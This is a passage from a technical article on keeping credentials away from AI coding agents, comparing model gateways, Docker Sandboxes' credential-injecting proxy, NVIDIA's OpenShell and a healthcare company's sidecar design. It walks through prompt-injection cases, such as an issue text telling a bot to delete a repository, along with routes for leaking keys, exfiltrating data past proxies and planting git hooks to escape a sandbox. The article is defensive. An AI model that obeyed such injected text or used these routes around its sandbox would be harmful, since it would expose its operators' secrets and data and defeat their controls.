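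An egress restriction doesn't prevent this, because the gateway and the provider are both approved destinations. The gateway does log the call under the gateway key's owner and, if recording is on, keeps the text. An investigator could at least find out what left the company, which AxonFlow's Gateway Mode can't guarantee.

The same thing can happen by accident. Redpanda warns that a token in a developer's own Claude Code settings takes precedence over the subscription login that passthrough is meant to forward. A developer who set up a token for a side project could unknowingly send company code through that project's account, which may have different terms for storing data or training on it.

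One remedy is to register each approved key with the gateway. The gateway would store a hash of the key, which can't be turned back into the key itself, and refuse any key whose hash wasn't on the list. This suits long-lived API keys. Subscription tokens change whenever the program renews its login, so the gateway would need a way to identify the account each token belongs to. The provider could also check credentials through a tenant restriction, in which the gateway adds the company's account number to each request and the provider refuses any credential from a different account.

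Storing the key in the gateway removes the problem for traffic that passes through it. The agent's `Authorization` header must then contain a credential that the gateway issued, so a request with an outsider's provider key fails before it reaches the provider.

### The case for passthrough

The best reason to accept these weaknesses is that developers can use their existing subscriptions. According to Redpanda, a developer can sign in to Claude Code with a Max, Team or Enterprise plan, and the gateway will forward that login to Anthropic. The plan covers the usage, whereas Anthropic charges the company for each token if the gateway uses a stored key. A company that already pays for subscriptions can add logging and content checks without paying twice for the same work. Redpanda's launch command supports this only for Claude Code. The gateway can also forward a subscription login for Codex,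 OpenAI's coding agent, but the developer has to configure that connection without the launch command.

Separate keys also let a company see the provider's actual charges for each agent or team. If one key leaks, its owner can revoke it at the provider, even if the gateway is down, without interrupting anyone else.

A gateway with stored keys can provide much of this. Redpanda can issue a gateway key to each user, and a deleted key stops working within a minute. Redpanda also breaks down spending by user, agent or model. An administrator who wants separate bills can create several entries for the same provider, each with a different stored key.

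Passthrough also avoids keeping agents' provider keys in a central store, so an intruder who copies the gateway's stored secrets won't find them there. An intruder who controls the running gateway can still read keys as they pass through, but only those used during the break-in.

In return, the company has to look after keys on every machine. Redpanda cites this work as a reason to buy a gateway, because when each team has its own key, someone has to replace keys and withdraw them from departing staff by hand. With passthrough, the company has to do that work again and also manage a gateway key for each person. Redpanda doesn't delete gateway keys automatically when someone leaves, so an administrator has to do it.

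For a developer with a subscription, the savings may justify the extra work. An unattended agent usually has no subscription, and it may read untrusted text all day. Giving it its own provider key adds a good deal of risk for little benefit, unless the key expires quickly.

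## Tuskira AI Agent Gateway: a gateway key in place of the provider's key

An unattended agent doesn't need a provider key if a gateway holds the key for it. Tuskira's AI Agent Gateway, open-source software that a company runs on its own machines, holds the credentials for both model and tool calls. Without the gateway, as Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes, a team might use Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and its own ticket bot, each with model keys and tool credentials in its configuration, on every laptop and build machine.

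Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for asking a server which tools it offers and then calling them. An MCP server for GitHub, for example, needs a GitHub token. The agent's configuration lists Tuskira's gateway as its MCP server, and the gateway keeps the GitHub token in its encrypted store. For model calls, the developer changes the base URL to the gateway's. The gateway supports OpenAI, Gemini and Anthropic, including Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock, and records each call's token count and estimated cost.

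### An allowed call and a refused one

Suppose the ticket bot reads GitHub issues and comments on them. Each of its requests carries a gateway key and the name of a profile, which is a set of permitted tools. When the bot asks to read an issue, the gateway checks the key, which belongs to a particular tenant (a customer or team with its own data) and role. It then confirms that the profile includes the tool for reading issues, takes the GitHub token from the store, attaches it to the call and forwards the call. The bot gets the text of the issue and never sees the token.

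The issue contains a prompt injection with instructions to delete the repository. The bot sends the delete call with the same key and profile. The key is valid, but the profile doesn't include the tool for deleting repositories, so the gateway logs the attempt and returns an error without forwarding the request to GitHub.

```
Allowed
  agent ---> gateway           gateway key + profile + "read issue"
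  gateway ---> GitHub server   GitHub token + "read issue"

Refused
  agent ---> gateway           gateway key + profile + "delete repository"
  gateway ---> agent           error
```

If the injection had made the bot try to post a misleading comment on every open issue, the gateway would have attached the token to each request and forwarded it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is a "confused deputy", a program that others can trick into using its authority for them. He recommends giving each agent only the permissions its job requires and restricting the destinations it can reach.

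### Why hiding a tool is not enough

An agent usually starts by requesting a list of available tools. Tuskira's gateway leaves out the ones the agent may not use, and it also checks every call. Checking calls is the stronger measure because a model can still request a tool that wasn't on its list. It might get the name from public documentation, a prompt injection, or a list it fetched before an administrator withdrew the tool. Code that the agent runs can also contact the gateway without going through the model.

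Red Hat Developer (2025) describes a gateway that filters its list of tools by user. A separate component checks the user's sign-in token, looks up the user's permissions and adds a signed list of permitted tools to the request. The gateway verifies the signature and returns only the tools on that list. An agent can't forge the signed list, but a later request to run a tool needs its own check because it is a separate message.

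Hiding tools is still useful because it gives the model fewer wrong choices and saves tokens, since the tool definitions go to the provider with every request. LiteLLM's *Gateway Auth Reference* describes a gateway that leaves hidden servers off the list and returns an error if an agent calls one anyway.

Checking only the tool's name may still allow too much. If a tool for reading files takes the repository's name as an input, a profile that includes the tool lets the agent read every repository the stored token can open. The company could prevent this by storing a token limited to one repository. Some gateways can also check inputs. LiteLLM lets an administrator list the parameters callers may use with each tool. Tetrate (2026) announced a product, built with the identity company Ory, that applies policy to parameters and can hold a risky call until someone approves it.

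### The agent still holds a secret

A gateway key is a bearer credential, and it can leak in the same ways as a provider key. Some products avoid this by giving the agent only a placeholder.

The advantage of a gateway key is that a thief can do less with it:

| | Provider key | Gateway key |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | At the provider's public address, usually from any computer | Only at the gateway, which may be on a private network |
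| What it permits | Whatever the provider's account settings allow | The models and tools an administrator has chosen |
| Budget | Often shared with everything else on the account | Can have its own |
| Expiry | Often none until someone revokes it | The company can set one when it creates the key |
| Revocation | Stops every agent that shares the key | Stops one agent, if each has its own key |

A hosted gateway with a public address lacks the protection of a private network, but it can restrict where requests come from. According to Workato's *Model Gateway*, for instance, a customer can attach a policy that limits a key to requests from certain IP addresses.

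LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* lists the limits an administrator can put on a key. For example, a key could be limited to two models and a budget of $100 every ten days, and expire after 30 days. A thief who used it unnoticed for all 30 days could spend about $300, a tiny fraction of what the startup in IBM's account lost in two days.

These limits help only if someone sets them. By default in LiteLLM, a key owned by an administrator can manage other keys, users and teams unless the key has its own list of permitted operations. Stealing such a key from an agent could do more damage than stealing an ordinary provider key, because the thief could use it to create new gateway keys. A company can write a rule that every new key must expire, but if the rule runs only when someone creates a key, a user can remove the expiry date afterwards. LiteLLM recommends a newer type of rule that also runs when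 someone edits or replaces a key.

Budgets can fail without anyone noticing. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns that a gateway running without a database can't enforce a budget. The gateway logs one warning at startup and then serves requests past the limit. In Zuplo's AI gateway, a policy makes callers present a key. New top-level teams get this policy by default, but an administrator can leave it out. Zuplo's *API key authentication* notes that anyone who knows the gateway's address can then spend the customer's money without a key.

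Each agent should have its own gateway key. Thakker points out that when agents share one credential behind a proxy, the logs can't show which agent made a call. Separate keys solve this in the gateway's log, but the provider still receives every call under the same provider key. If one agent breaks the provider's rules, the provider may not be able to tell it from the others and could restrict the whole account. LiteLLM has a setting, off by default, that labels each chat request with a hash of the gateway key. Some providers use this label to trace abuse to a single user, but others discard it.

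The location of the credential store also matters. Thakker says that putting a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. Tuskira's gateway runs on macOS and Linux, so a developer could run it on the same laptop as the agent. Encrypting the store may not help much in that case, because the gateway must be able to decrypt it, and a shell command launched by the agent might be able to read whatever the gateway reads. Running the gateway on a separate machine gives better protection, although a store that holds everyone's credentials is also a better target for thieves.

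### Binding a key to a profile

In Tuskira's gateway, the agent names its profile in a request header. If an administrator hasn't bound its gateway key to a profile, the gateway accepts whichever name the agent sends. Help Net Security warns that someone who steals an unbound key can therefore request any profile.

The danger is clearest in a continuous integration (CI) system, which automatically builds and tests software when developers change it. It runs a lot of outside code and produces long logs, so a key can leak in many ways. Tuskira's sample CI profile allows only one tool. Suppose a company uses that profile for its CI system, and the tool posts test results. The company also has a "developer" profile, with tools for changing code and merging it into the product.

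The build system's key then leaks in a log. If the key is unbound, the thief can write "developer" in the header and change the product's code, because the one-tool limit applies only when the caller asks for the CI profile. If the key is bound to the CI profile, the gateway blocks the tools for changing code whatever the header contains. The thief can still post false test results, which could lead someone to release broken software, so the company still has to revoke the key.

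An unbound key may be convenient for a developer who switches between kinds of work, but an unattended agent does the same job every time and has little use for one. Before relying on profiles, an administrator can test each key by sending a request that names a different profile and asks for a tool the key's own profile doesn't include. The gateway should refuse the request.

Other gateways treat names supplied by the caller more cautiously. In Zuplo's AI gateway, each key belongs to one application, and the gateway returns a 403 error if the request URL names a different one. LiteLLM lets a request name an end user, then allows only the tools permitted for both that user and the key. A caller might avoid one user's restrictions by giving a false name, but still couldn't use a tool that the key's permissions exclude.

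### Defaults in the demonstration setup

Tuskira supplies a demonstration setup for trying the gateway quickly. It stores up to 1 MiB (about a million characters of English text) of the body of each model request and response so that the gateway's console can display them. Very few requests are longer than that, so the store will contain nearly everything the agents send, including source code and any passwords in it. One setting turns the storage off.

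These copies multiply because an agent resends its conversation with each model call. If an agent reads a password file after the third of 40 calls, and its software doesn't shorten the conversation, the remaining 37 requests all contain the password. Changing the password makes those copies harmless, but there is no similar fix for copies of a customer's medical history. A company that wants to keep request bodies for investigations should decide in advance who can read them and when to delete them.

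The second default lets the gateway connect to the machine it runs on and to loopback addresses, which a computer uses to contact itself. It is set in Tuskira's file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of programs from one configuration file. This access is useful for testing a tool server on a laptop, but on a shared server, an attacker who could choose where the gateway connects might use it to reach a database or an administrator's page that outsiders can't contact directly. Tuskira tells users to remove both exceptions on anything shared.

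Without those exceptions, the gateway refuses private and loopback addresses. It always blocks the cloud metadata address, where a cloud server can get credentials for its own account.

### Replacing a key

Companies replace keys on a schedule, when an employee leaves, or after a suspected leak. If 30 agents share one provider key and have no gateway, someone has to update 30 configurations. With a gateway, an administrator creates a new key at the provider, puts it in the gateway's store, checks that calls work, and revokes the old one. This takes one update, and the agents keep their gateway keys.

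The difference matters most after a key is stolen. Without a gateway, the company can either revoke the key immediately, which stops all 30 agents, or leave it working until every agent has a new one. At ten minutes per agent, one person would need five hours to replace it, and the thief could use the key throughout. With the gateway, replacing the key takes about ten minutes.

Gateway keys need replacing too. If one leaks, the company has to update one agent, but replacing all 30 on a schedule still takes 30 updates. Workato advertises that customers can rotate an access key without changing the applications that use it. This makes sense for the provider's key, but an application that presents an access key has to receive the new one. In *Managing API Keys for AI Agents*, a post for Zuplo, Davies (2026) acknowledges that delivering a new key is up to the customer and suggests a web portal,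 an automatic notification or a service that agents check regularly.

Keeping both the old and new keys valid for a time prevents an agent from failing in the middle of a task. Davies says this overlap is typically 24 to 72 hours for routine changes, and 7 to 14 days for scheduled changes in larger operations. A thief can also use the old key during the overlap, so Davies advises deleting a key immediately if someone is abusing it.

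LiteLLM can replace gateway keys automatically, for example every 90 days, but by default it cancels the old key as soon as it creates the new one. Unless the administrator sets an overlap period, an agent that hasn't received the new key will stop working.

### How long a revoked key keeps working

Checking a key in a central database takes time, so many gateways cache the result, keeping a local copy to reuse for a while. Zuplo's *API Key Authentication Policy* gives a default cache lifetime of 60 seconds and warns that a cached result remains valid even if someone deletes the key.

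For example, suppose the gateway looks up a key at noon and caches the result, and an administrator revokes the key five seconds later. The gateway keeps accepting the key until the cached result expires at 12:01, then refuses it after the next lookup. In those 55 seconds, a thief making 300 calls a minute could make 275 more calls, and the looping agent that spent $20 a minute would cost the company about another $18.

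A shorter cache lifetime reduces the loss but requires more lookups. At 300 calls a minute, a 60-second cache replaces 300 lookups with one, while a 10-second cache needs six. Zuplo's AI gateway uses 10 seconds as both the default and the minimum. Each call there can cost a noticeable amount, and an occasional lookup is hard to notice next to the model's response time. Even a short lifetime may be too long for tool calls, since a single call can delete a repository.

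The delay also depends on where the gateway keeps its cache. Ory's *Caching and consistency* describes two arrangements for Talos, the company's software for checking keys. If all copies of Talos share one cache, revoking a key takes effect everywhere at once. If each copy has its own cache, the copy that handles the revocation stops accepting the key immediately, but the others can keep accepting it until their cached results expire, which takes five minutes by default. Someone who tests only the copy that handled the revocation could wrongly conclude that revocation is instant everywhere.

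Portkey's *Cache Behavior* describes a gateway that caches keys for up to seven days but checks with a central service every minute and deletes its copies of any keys that have changed. Revocation should therefore normally take about a minute. If the gateway lost contact with the central service, a revoked key could keep working for days, so a company using this design needs an alert for failed updates.

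OpenAI says revoking a provider key takes a few seconds, which is faster than most of these delays. In an emergency, though, an administrator may hesitate to revoke a provider key that 30 agents share, and this can easily last longer than a minute. Revoking one agent's gateway key leaves the other 29 agents running.

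## Docker Sandboxes: adding the real key after the request leaves the agent

Docker Sandboxes runs a coding agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, on the developer's computer (the host). The agent has only a placeholder, so it has no provider key to leak. The real key stays on the host, where a proxy adds it to each request after the request leaves the sandbox.

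With Redpanda's and Tuskira's gateways, a developer has to give the agent a new base URL. Docker's proxy instead intercepts traffic to the usual addresses, so the agent calls OpenAI or GitHub as if it had its own key. This also suits tools that developers would rather not reconfigure, such as GitHub's command-line program.

### From the keychain to the provider

According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the developer runs a command on the host, names a service such as OpenAI, and enters the key at a prompt. Docker puts the key in the operating system's keychain, which controls access for each application. On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker stores it in a file with restricted permissions, and any program that can read the file can take the key.

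Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally contain the key has a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. Docker's *Architecture* divides an authenticated request into six steps:

1. The agent prepares a request with the placeholder in it.
2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy on the host.
3. The proxy checks whether the network policy permits the destination.
4. The proxy looks up the credential for that destination.
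5. The proxy replaces the placeholder in the header with the real key and forwards the request.
6. The response returns to the agent through the proxy.

A request to OpenAI would change like this:

```
Leaving the sandbox
  POST /v1/responses
  Host: api.openai.com
  Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed

Leaving the host
  POST /v1/responses
  Host: api.openai.com
  Authorization: Bearer <real OpenAI key>
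```

For the services Docker supports by default, the proxy adds the real key whatever value the environment variable has, so the placeholder doesn't act as a password. A thief who copies the placeholder to another computer gains nothing, whereas a stolen gateway key would work from anywhere that can reach the gateway. But any program inside the sandbox can make authenticated calls, because the proxy doesn't require a secret from it.

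Overwriting the header also prevents a leak that passthrough allows, in which an agent sends company files to OpenAI under an attacker's key. The proxy replaces that key with the developer's, so the files don't reach the attacker's account. This works only if the developer has stored a key for the service and the attacker's key is in the header that the proxy overwrites.

Some agents check the format of a key when they start and would reject `proxy-managed`. For these, Docker has an experimental feature called custom secrets, which gives the agent a placeholder whose format the developer can choose. The proxy substitutes the real key wherever the placeholder appears in a request header. An attacker's key contains no placeholder, so the proxy would presumably forward it unchanged.

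For Claude Code, Codex and some other agents, Docker can also handle sign-in on the host and keep the resulting token there. The best argument for passthrough is that developers can use their existing subscriptions, and this weakens it because a login no longer has to be in the agent's environment. However, Docker warns that a kit, an add-on package for sandboxes, can undo this protection by turning on "OAuth passthrough", which sends the real token into the sandbox.

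When a developer replaces a stored key, running sandboxes use the new one without a restart. Docker can also fetch keys from a password manager such as 1Password, but by default it reuses each fetched key for 55 minutes. If someone changes a key there and immediately revokes the old one, the proxy may keep sending the revoked key for up to 55 minutes, and the agent's calls will fail. Developers can shorten this period or make Docker fetch the key for every use.

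### Editing encrypted traffic

To change a header, Docker's proxy has to terminate the agent's TLS connection, which means convincing the agent that it is OpenAI.

Docker's proxy reads the agent's encrypted requests by using a certificate, a signed document that confirms a server's identity. A computer accepts a certificate if it trusts the certificate authority that signed it, and the sandbox trusts the proxy's own certificate authority. When the agent connects to `api.openai.com`, the proxy presents a certificate for that name, which lets it decrypt the request and change the header before sending it on. Docker's *Network policies*, written for an earlier version of the product, calls the proxy a man-in-the-middle, a term usually used for an attacker who does this without permission.

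Anyone with the authority's private key could impersonate any website to a machine that trusts that authority. Some products therefore create a separate authority for each sandbox. In Lens Agents, a platform for running agents, each sandbox generates an authority when it starts, keeps the private key in memory, and destroys it on exit, according to Lens' *Credential Bindings*. A stolen key would be useless against other sandboxes or the developer's browser because they don't trust that authority. Cloudflare (2026) also creates an authority for each sandbox, but keeps the private key in a sidecar, a helper process next to the sandbox, where the agent can't read it.

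Docker's proxy doesn't decrypt everything. Its log shows which of several routes a request took, and Docker's *Monitoring policies* and Docker's *Troubleshooting* together explain what happens on each:

| Route in the log | Decrypts traffic | Can add a credential |
|---|---|---|
| `forward` | Yes | Yes |
| `forward-bypass` | No | No |
| `transparent` | No | No |
| `network` (SSH and other non-web traffic) | No | No |

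*Docker Sandboxes*, from the documentation for Varlock, another tool that keeps secrets from agents, says that Docker decrypts traffic only to hosts it has credentials for. This keeps more of the developer's traffic private, but the proxy can't inspect what the agent sends to other hosts.

### Requests that are hard to change

Some programs pin certificates, meaning they accept only one particular certificate for a service, or only certificates from one particular authority. Pinning is meant to prevent interception, so these programs won't connect through the proxy. Docker's earlier version let developers exempt such a host from decryption, but the proxy then couldn't add a key. The program would need a real key inside the sandbox or would have to do without authentication.

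Containers can cause a similar failure by accident. Each container has its own list of trusted certificate authorities, which may not include the proxy's. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a thread on Docker's forum, a user reported that a documentation search failed with a certificate error and asked how to make containers trust the proxy. If a container isn't set up to use the forward proxy, its requests take the `transparent` route instead and leave without a credential. These failures don't expose the key, but a frustrated developer may try to fix them by pasting the real key into the sandbox.

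AWS software signs each request with its secret instead of sending the secret. If the software signs with a placeholder, the signature will be wrong, so the proxy has to calculate a new one with the real secret rather than just replace a header value. NVIDIA's *Providers* says that OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in sandboxes, does this for AWS requests. Lens uses temporary AWS credentials with labels that identify the agent, so AWS's own log can show which agent made a call even when several share the same permissions.

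**Non-web protocols.** These proxies can edit only HTTP requests. A program that connects to a database using the database's own protocol has no HTTP header to replace, so it usually needs a real password, preferably a short-lived one with few permissions. With SSH, which developers use to log in to servers and upload code, the private key can stay on the host, where a helper program called an SSH agent uses it to produce signatures on request. Docker forwards requests from the sandbox to this program by default, so any code in the sandbox, including a malicious script, can authenticate as the developer, though it can't copy the key.

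Some services expect the key as a query parameter, a value at the end of the web address. Docker's custom secrets don't work with these services because the proxy replaces placeholders only in headers, not in the address or body of a request. OpenShell's proxy can also replace them in query parameters and in the path of an address, so it works with more services. But servers often log web addresses, so the real key may end up in their logs.

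Replacing placeholders in the body of a request is riskier. Suppose an agent posts a comment on GitHub that contains the placeholder for its GitHub token. If the proxy replaces every placeholder, the comment will contain the real token, which the agent and anyone else with access can read. A rule restricting destinations won't prevent this, because GitHub is an approved destination. In May 2026, Docker's *Credentials* still said that the proxy replaced custom placeholders anywhere in a request. Docker now replaces them only in headers, and OpenShell replaces placeholders in a body only if an administrator allows it for that destination.

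### Binding a key to its destination

The proxy must add each key only to requests for the service that issued it. Otherwise, an attacker could make the agent call a server the attacker controls, and the proxy would send the real key to that server.

Docker lists the domains for each service, with four for OpenAI, including `api.openai.com`, and six for GitHub. If a prompt injection makes the agent send a request to some other domain, the network policy may block it. If the policy allows the domain, the attacker receives the placeholder `proxy-managed` instead of the real key.

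OpenShell makes these two checks separately. The network policy must allow both the calling program and its destination, and the credential must be bound to the destination's host, port and path. In NVIDIA's example, a request that carries a GitHub token's placeholder to an upload server gets a 403 error even if the network policy allows that server, because the token is bound only to GitHub's addresses.

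This protection appears to be recent. The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's page says the proxy replaced placeholders before forwarding requests but mentions no binding to destinations. If the product worked as that page describes, an agent could have disclosed a key by sending its placeholder to any permitted address where the proxy decrypted traffic.

Docker's custom secrets accept wildcards, which can cover more than the developer intended. For example, `*.example.com` includes `api.example.com`, but also a forgotten test server or a subdomain that the company lets customers use. Docker is stricter with private container registries, the servers that store packaged software. A registry may use a separate address for sign-in. The proxy sends the credential to an outside address only if its host and path exactly match the ones the developer approved, so even an extra slash at the end prevents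 a match.

Kits create another way to misdirect a key, because each kit declares which credentials it needs and which domains should receive them. A malicious kit could request the developer's GitHub token and have it sent to the kit author's server. Docker therefore asks the developer to approve the domains before a third-party kit can use a credential, and asks again if the kit later requests domains the developer hasn't approved. In automated jobs, nobody is present to approve the domains, so the sandbox starts without the credential. The safeguard depends on the developer reading the list of domains, although by default Docker also accepts kits only from Docker Hub.

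Domain fronting can also cause a proxy to send the key to the wrong site. A large hosting company may serve thousands of customers' sites from the same machines. When a program connects, it sends a site's name to set up encryption, then sends a site's name again inside the encrypted request. In domain fronting, the two names differ. Vercel, which also runs sandboxes, warns that its list of allowed domains controls the first name but not necessarily the site that receives the request. A proxy that checks only the first name could therefore add the key to a request bound for another customer's site. Since the proxy already decrypts these requests, it can check that both names match before adding the key.

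### Making traffic use the proxy

Programs usually get a proxy's address from the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but a program can ignore these and connect directly. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* explains that domain filtering in the company's sandboxes depends on tools obeying the variables, unless the customer adds a firewall rule that forces all traffic through the proxy. The customer must add this rule when creating the sandbox, because Blaxel rejects later changes.

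A direct connection doesn't expose the stored key, because the request carries only a placeholder, which the provider rejects. However, the agent can still send out anything else it has read, such as source code or a password from a configuration file, and the proxy won't log it. The attacker's own key would also work, because no proxy overwrites it. Forced routing therefore protects the company's data and records more than it protects the key.

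In Docker's product, a program can't avoid the proxy by ignoring the variables. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, all outgoing TCP traffic (the kind that web requests, SSH and most databases use) passes through the host. Traffic that doesn't use the forward proxy takes the `transparent` route, where the same destination rules apply. Docker also applies its network policy to domain name lookups, which attackers sometimes use to smuggle out data, and blocks other non-TCP traffic by default.

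Docker enforces these rules outside the microVM. This matters because the agent has administrator rights inside it, so a malicious command could change any proxy setting or firewall rule there.

### When the destination sends the key back

The agent never sees the request that leaves the host, but it receives the real key if an approved service repeats the request's headers in its response. Debugging pages do this deliberately, and a badly written error message might do it by accident. The key is then as exposed as any other secret in the agent's conversation.

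NVIDIA says OpenShell's proxy doesn't rewrite the content of responses. Docker masks the tokens it receives during a sign-in, but for ordinary calls it says only that the response returns to the agent through the proxy. A proxy could search each response for the key and remove it. This would catch a key repeated in a simple error message, but not one that the service had encoded differently or that was split between two parts of a streamed response.

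Limiting each key to a few destinations protects it better. A model provider has little reason to repeat a customer's key, but a company's internal test server may return every header it receives, including the key. Before approving a service, an administrator can store a dummy value as its credential, call the service from a sandbox, and search the responses for that value. Short-lived credentials also help.

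### Using a key without seeing it

Keeping the key on the host doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload*, a 2026 post on Docker's blog, warns that the proxy filters by domain and not by content. If GitHub is on the allowed list, the proxy can't distinguish copying a repository from publishing a file of passwords in a public note. A stored GitHub token makes publishing the file easier, because the proxy signs the agent in as the developer.

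Docker's proxy won't stop a runaway agent from spending money at an approved provider. To limit spending, a developer could set the agent's base URL to a gateway with budgets and a list of permitted models, then have the proxy add the gateway key. The sandbox would contain neither the provider key nor the gateway key.

By default, a new sandbox started with Docker's `run` command can read and change the developer's current folder. If that folder contains real keys, the agent can read them, and the proxy doesn't protect them. Docker's clone mode gives the agent its own copy of the repository to edit, but the agent can still read the original folder, including files that Git ignores. Docker advises developers to keep secrets outside the project folder.

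An agent with write access to the folder can also plant code that runs later on the host. For example, Git runs certain scripts, called hooks, whenever a developer saves a change to the project's history. A malicious hook would run outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights, and might be able to request keys from the programs that supply them to the proxy. Clone mode prevents this by making the original folder read-only. Docker similarly warns that if the agent can edit a script that fetches keys for the proxy, it can run code on the host.

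### Which OpenShell traffic carries a real key

NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (March 2026) seems to contradict itself about OpenShell. It says that the agent receives credentials as environment variables, but also that agent code never handles the real values. The second claim would be false if the variables contained real keys.

NVIDIA's current documentation resolves the contradiction. OpenShell sets the environment variables to placeholders, and the proxy replaces these with the real credentials when a request leaves the sandbox. The May version describes the same behavior. The claim that the agent has no real key therefore applies to GitHub tokens and other tool credentials as well as model keys, if OpenShell supplied them.

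Model calls can take a second route that needs no placeholder. OpenShell gives each sandbox an address, `inference.local`. When the agent sends a model request there, a component NVIDIA calls the privacy router removes any credential in the request, adds the one an administrator has configured, and forwards the request to the chosen model. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (June 2026) makes its strongest claim about this route, that the agent never possesses the real key.

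An agent can bypass `inference.local` by calling a provider's public address directly. NVIDIA explains that only the sandbox's network policy then decides whether the call can proceed. OpenShell would still replace a valid placeholder on such a call. But if the agent had an attacker's real key, the proxy would find no placeholder to replace, and the call could use the attacker's account. On a call to `inference.local`, the privacy router would remove that key. A company that wants all model use on its own account should therefore block the providers' public addresses and allow only `inference.local`.

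OpenShell's privacy router does not add a credential for every provider. For Amazon Bedrock, it expects a separate service, which the company must run, to authenticate the call. NVIDIA also says that its Anthropic connection needs an API key and that Claude subscribers must create one. They would then pay for each token, whereas Docker's sign-in on the host can keep a Claude Code login out of the sandbox.

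### One proxy for many agents

Docker's design suits a developer with a laptop and a few keys. A company with hundreds of agents may prefer to keep its credentials in one place. Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets, sells *Agent Proxy* for this purpose. An administrator writes a rule such as "add the Stripe key to requests for `api.stripe.com`", and the proxy fetches the key from Infisical's store. It can add the key by setting a header or replacing a placeholder. Infisical says the proxy starts using a changed key within a minute, with no need to restart the agents.

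The proxy serves many agents at once, so it has to identify which agent sent each request. Infisical gives every agent its own identity and lets administrators limit the services each identity can use. As with separate gateway keys, a company can block one agent without stopping the others, but it has to protect each identity from theft.

Infisical starts each agent through a wrapper that sets up the proxy and makes the agent trust the proxy's certificates. The company says this works for any program that respects an HTTP proxy. A program that doesn't would need a network rule like Blaxel's to keep it from connecting directly.

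Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* recommends putting such a proxy on a private network, because anyone who could reach a public one might use it to make calls with the company's credentials. The proxy should also be close to the agents, because they may make hundreds of calls in a row and distance adds a small delay to each. Infisical doesn't consider it safe to run the agent and proxy in two containers on the same machine, because the containers share a kernel and a single flaw in it could expose the keys. Docker's microVMs avoid this weakness by giving each sandbox its own kernel.

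Anthropic uses a credential proxy in Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Infisical quotes Anthropic as saying that "the harness is never made aware of the credentials". The harness is the program that sends prompts to the model and carries out the model's tool calls. In a Docker sandbox, the harness and the code it runs share a microVM, and the proxy handles requests from both in the same way. Keeping credentials out of the harness matters even when the code runs elsewhere, because the harness handles the conversation.

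## A healthcare company's agents: moving scattered keys into a sidecar proxy

A company whose agents are already running has to find its keys before it can move them behind a proxy. *Caging the Agents*, a March 2026 paper by Saikat Maiti, describes this work at a healthcare technology company with nine agents in production. Maiti writes as one of the people responsible for the agents but doesn't name the company. According to his RSA Conference speaker profile, he is chief trust officer at Commure, which supplies AI-based systems to healthcare providers.

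The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging services, files and a shell. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, notes that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls. Maiti's research and development agents use GitHub and the project tracker Linear, while his operations agents use Slack and Telegram. He treats every weakness as a possible violation of HIPAA, the US law that protects health records.

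Maiti reports on 90 days of deployment, during which the company introduced three machine images (templates for setting up a server). But he dates the first image 3 February and the third 9 March, 34 days later. Even at the end of March, the first image was only 56 days old, so either the 90 days began before it was introduced or the figure is too high.

### What the audit found

On 11 March, the company audited the nine virtual machines that the agents ran on. The auditor was another OpenClaw agent, named Tony, which logged in to each machine and searched for secrets in startup files, command histories, configuration files and workspaces. It found problems on three machines:

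| Finding | Grade | Machine | Problem | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | High | Galadriel | 12 credentials in a shell startup file | Fixed |
| H2 | High | Galadriel | OpenClaw configuration readable by every user | Fixed |
| H3 | High | Boromir | OpenClaw configuration readable by every user | Fixed |
| H4 | High | Gandalf | Amazon Bedrock key in a shell startup file | Fixed |
| M1–M3 | Medium | Gandalf | `.env` files scattered through the workspace | Open |
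| M4 | Medium | Boromir | `.env` file with tokens in the workspace | Open |

The other six machines had nothing graded above low.

A shell runs its startup file when it opens, so any command launched from that shell on Galadriel could inherit all 12 credentials. An `.env` file lists settings that a program loads when it starts. The audit graded these files medium, but they may be just as exposed to prompt injection because they are in the agent's working folder.

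Tony fixed the four high-severity findings the same day. It deleted the exported keys from the startup files, saved backups, restricted the configuration files to their owners, and checked the result. A backup made before the deletion would still contain the keys. The new file permissions keep out other users, but OpenClaw has to read its own configuration, so a command launched by the agent can probably read it too. Maiti's list of fixes also doesn't include replacing the keys, so any copy in an old log or conversation would still work.

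The audit agent is also a risk. It can log in to all nine machines, and its credentials are in files that only their owner can read, the same protection that H2 and H3 received. Maiti calls the agent the most valuable target in the fleet. He limits its cloud permissions and records its actions in logs that it can't change. He suggests that future designs could use an ordinary scanner or separate the power to scan from the power to make repairs.

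### One call through the sidecar

Maiti's more thorough remedy is to give the agent no keys. In his design, each agent runs in a Kubernetes pod, a group of containers that share a network connection. One container runs the agent, and another, the sidecar, holds the agent's credentials for Anthropic, GitHub, Linear and Google Cloud.

Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* explains that a sidecar always shares the main container's network but shares stored files only if an administrator sets this up. The agent can therefore call the sidecar through `localhost`, a loopback address, without having access to the file that contains the keys. A model call has two parts:

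```
Agent to sidecar
  localhost:8443/v1/messages         prompt, no Anthropic key

Sidecar to Anthropic
  api.anthropic.com/v1/messages      prompt + Anthropic key
```

The sidecar returns Anthropic's response to the agent. The agent sends its requests directly to the sidecar, so the sidecar doesn't have to intercept encrypted traffic as Docker's proxy does, but a developer has to give the agent a local address for each service.

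The sidecar enforces three rules, for which Maiti gives no values:

- A rate limit restricts how often the agent can call.
- A destination list restricts where the sidecar will send requests.
- A payload limit restricts the size of each request.

These rules slow an attacker down more than they stop one. If the sidecar allows 60 requests a minute of up to 1 MB each, an attacker could split 50 MB of patient records into 50 requests and send them to an approved service in less than a minute. The looping agent from the earlier example made only 40 calls a minute, so it would stay under the rate limit and keep spending unless there were also a budget.

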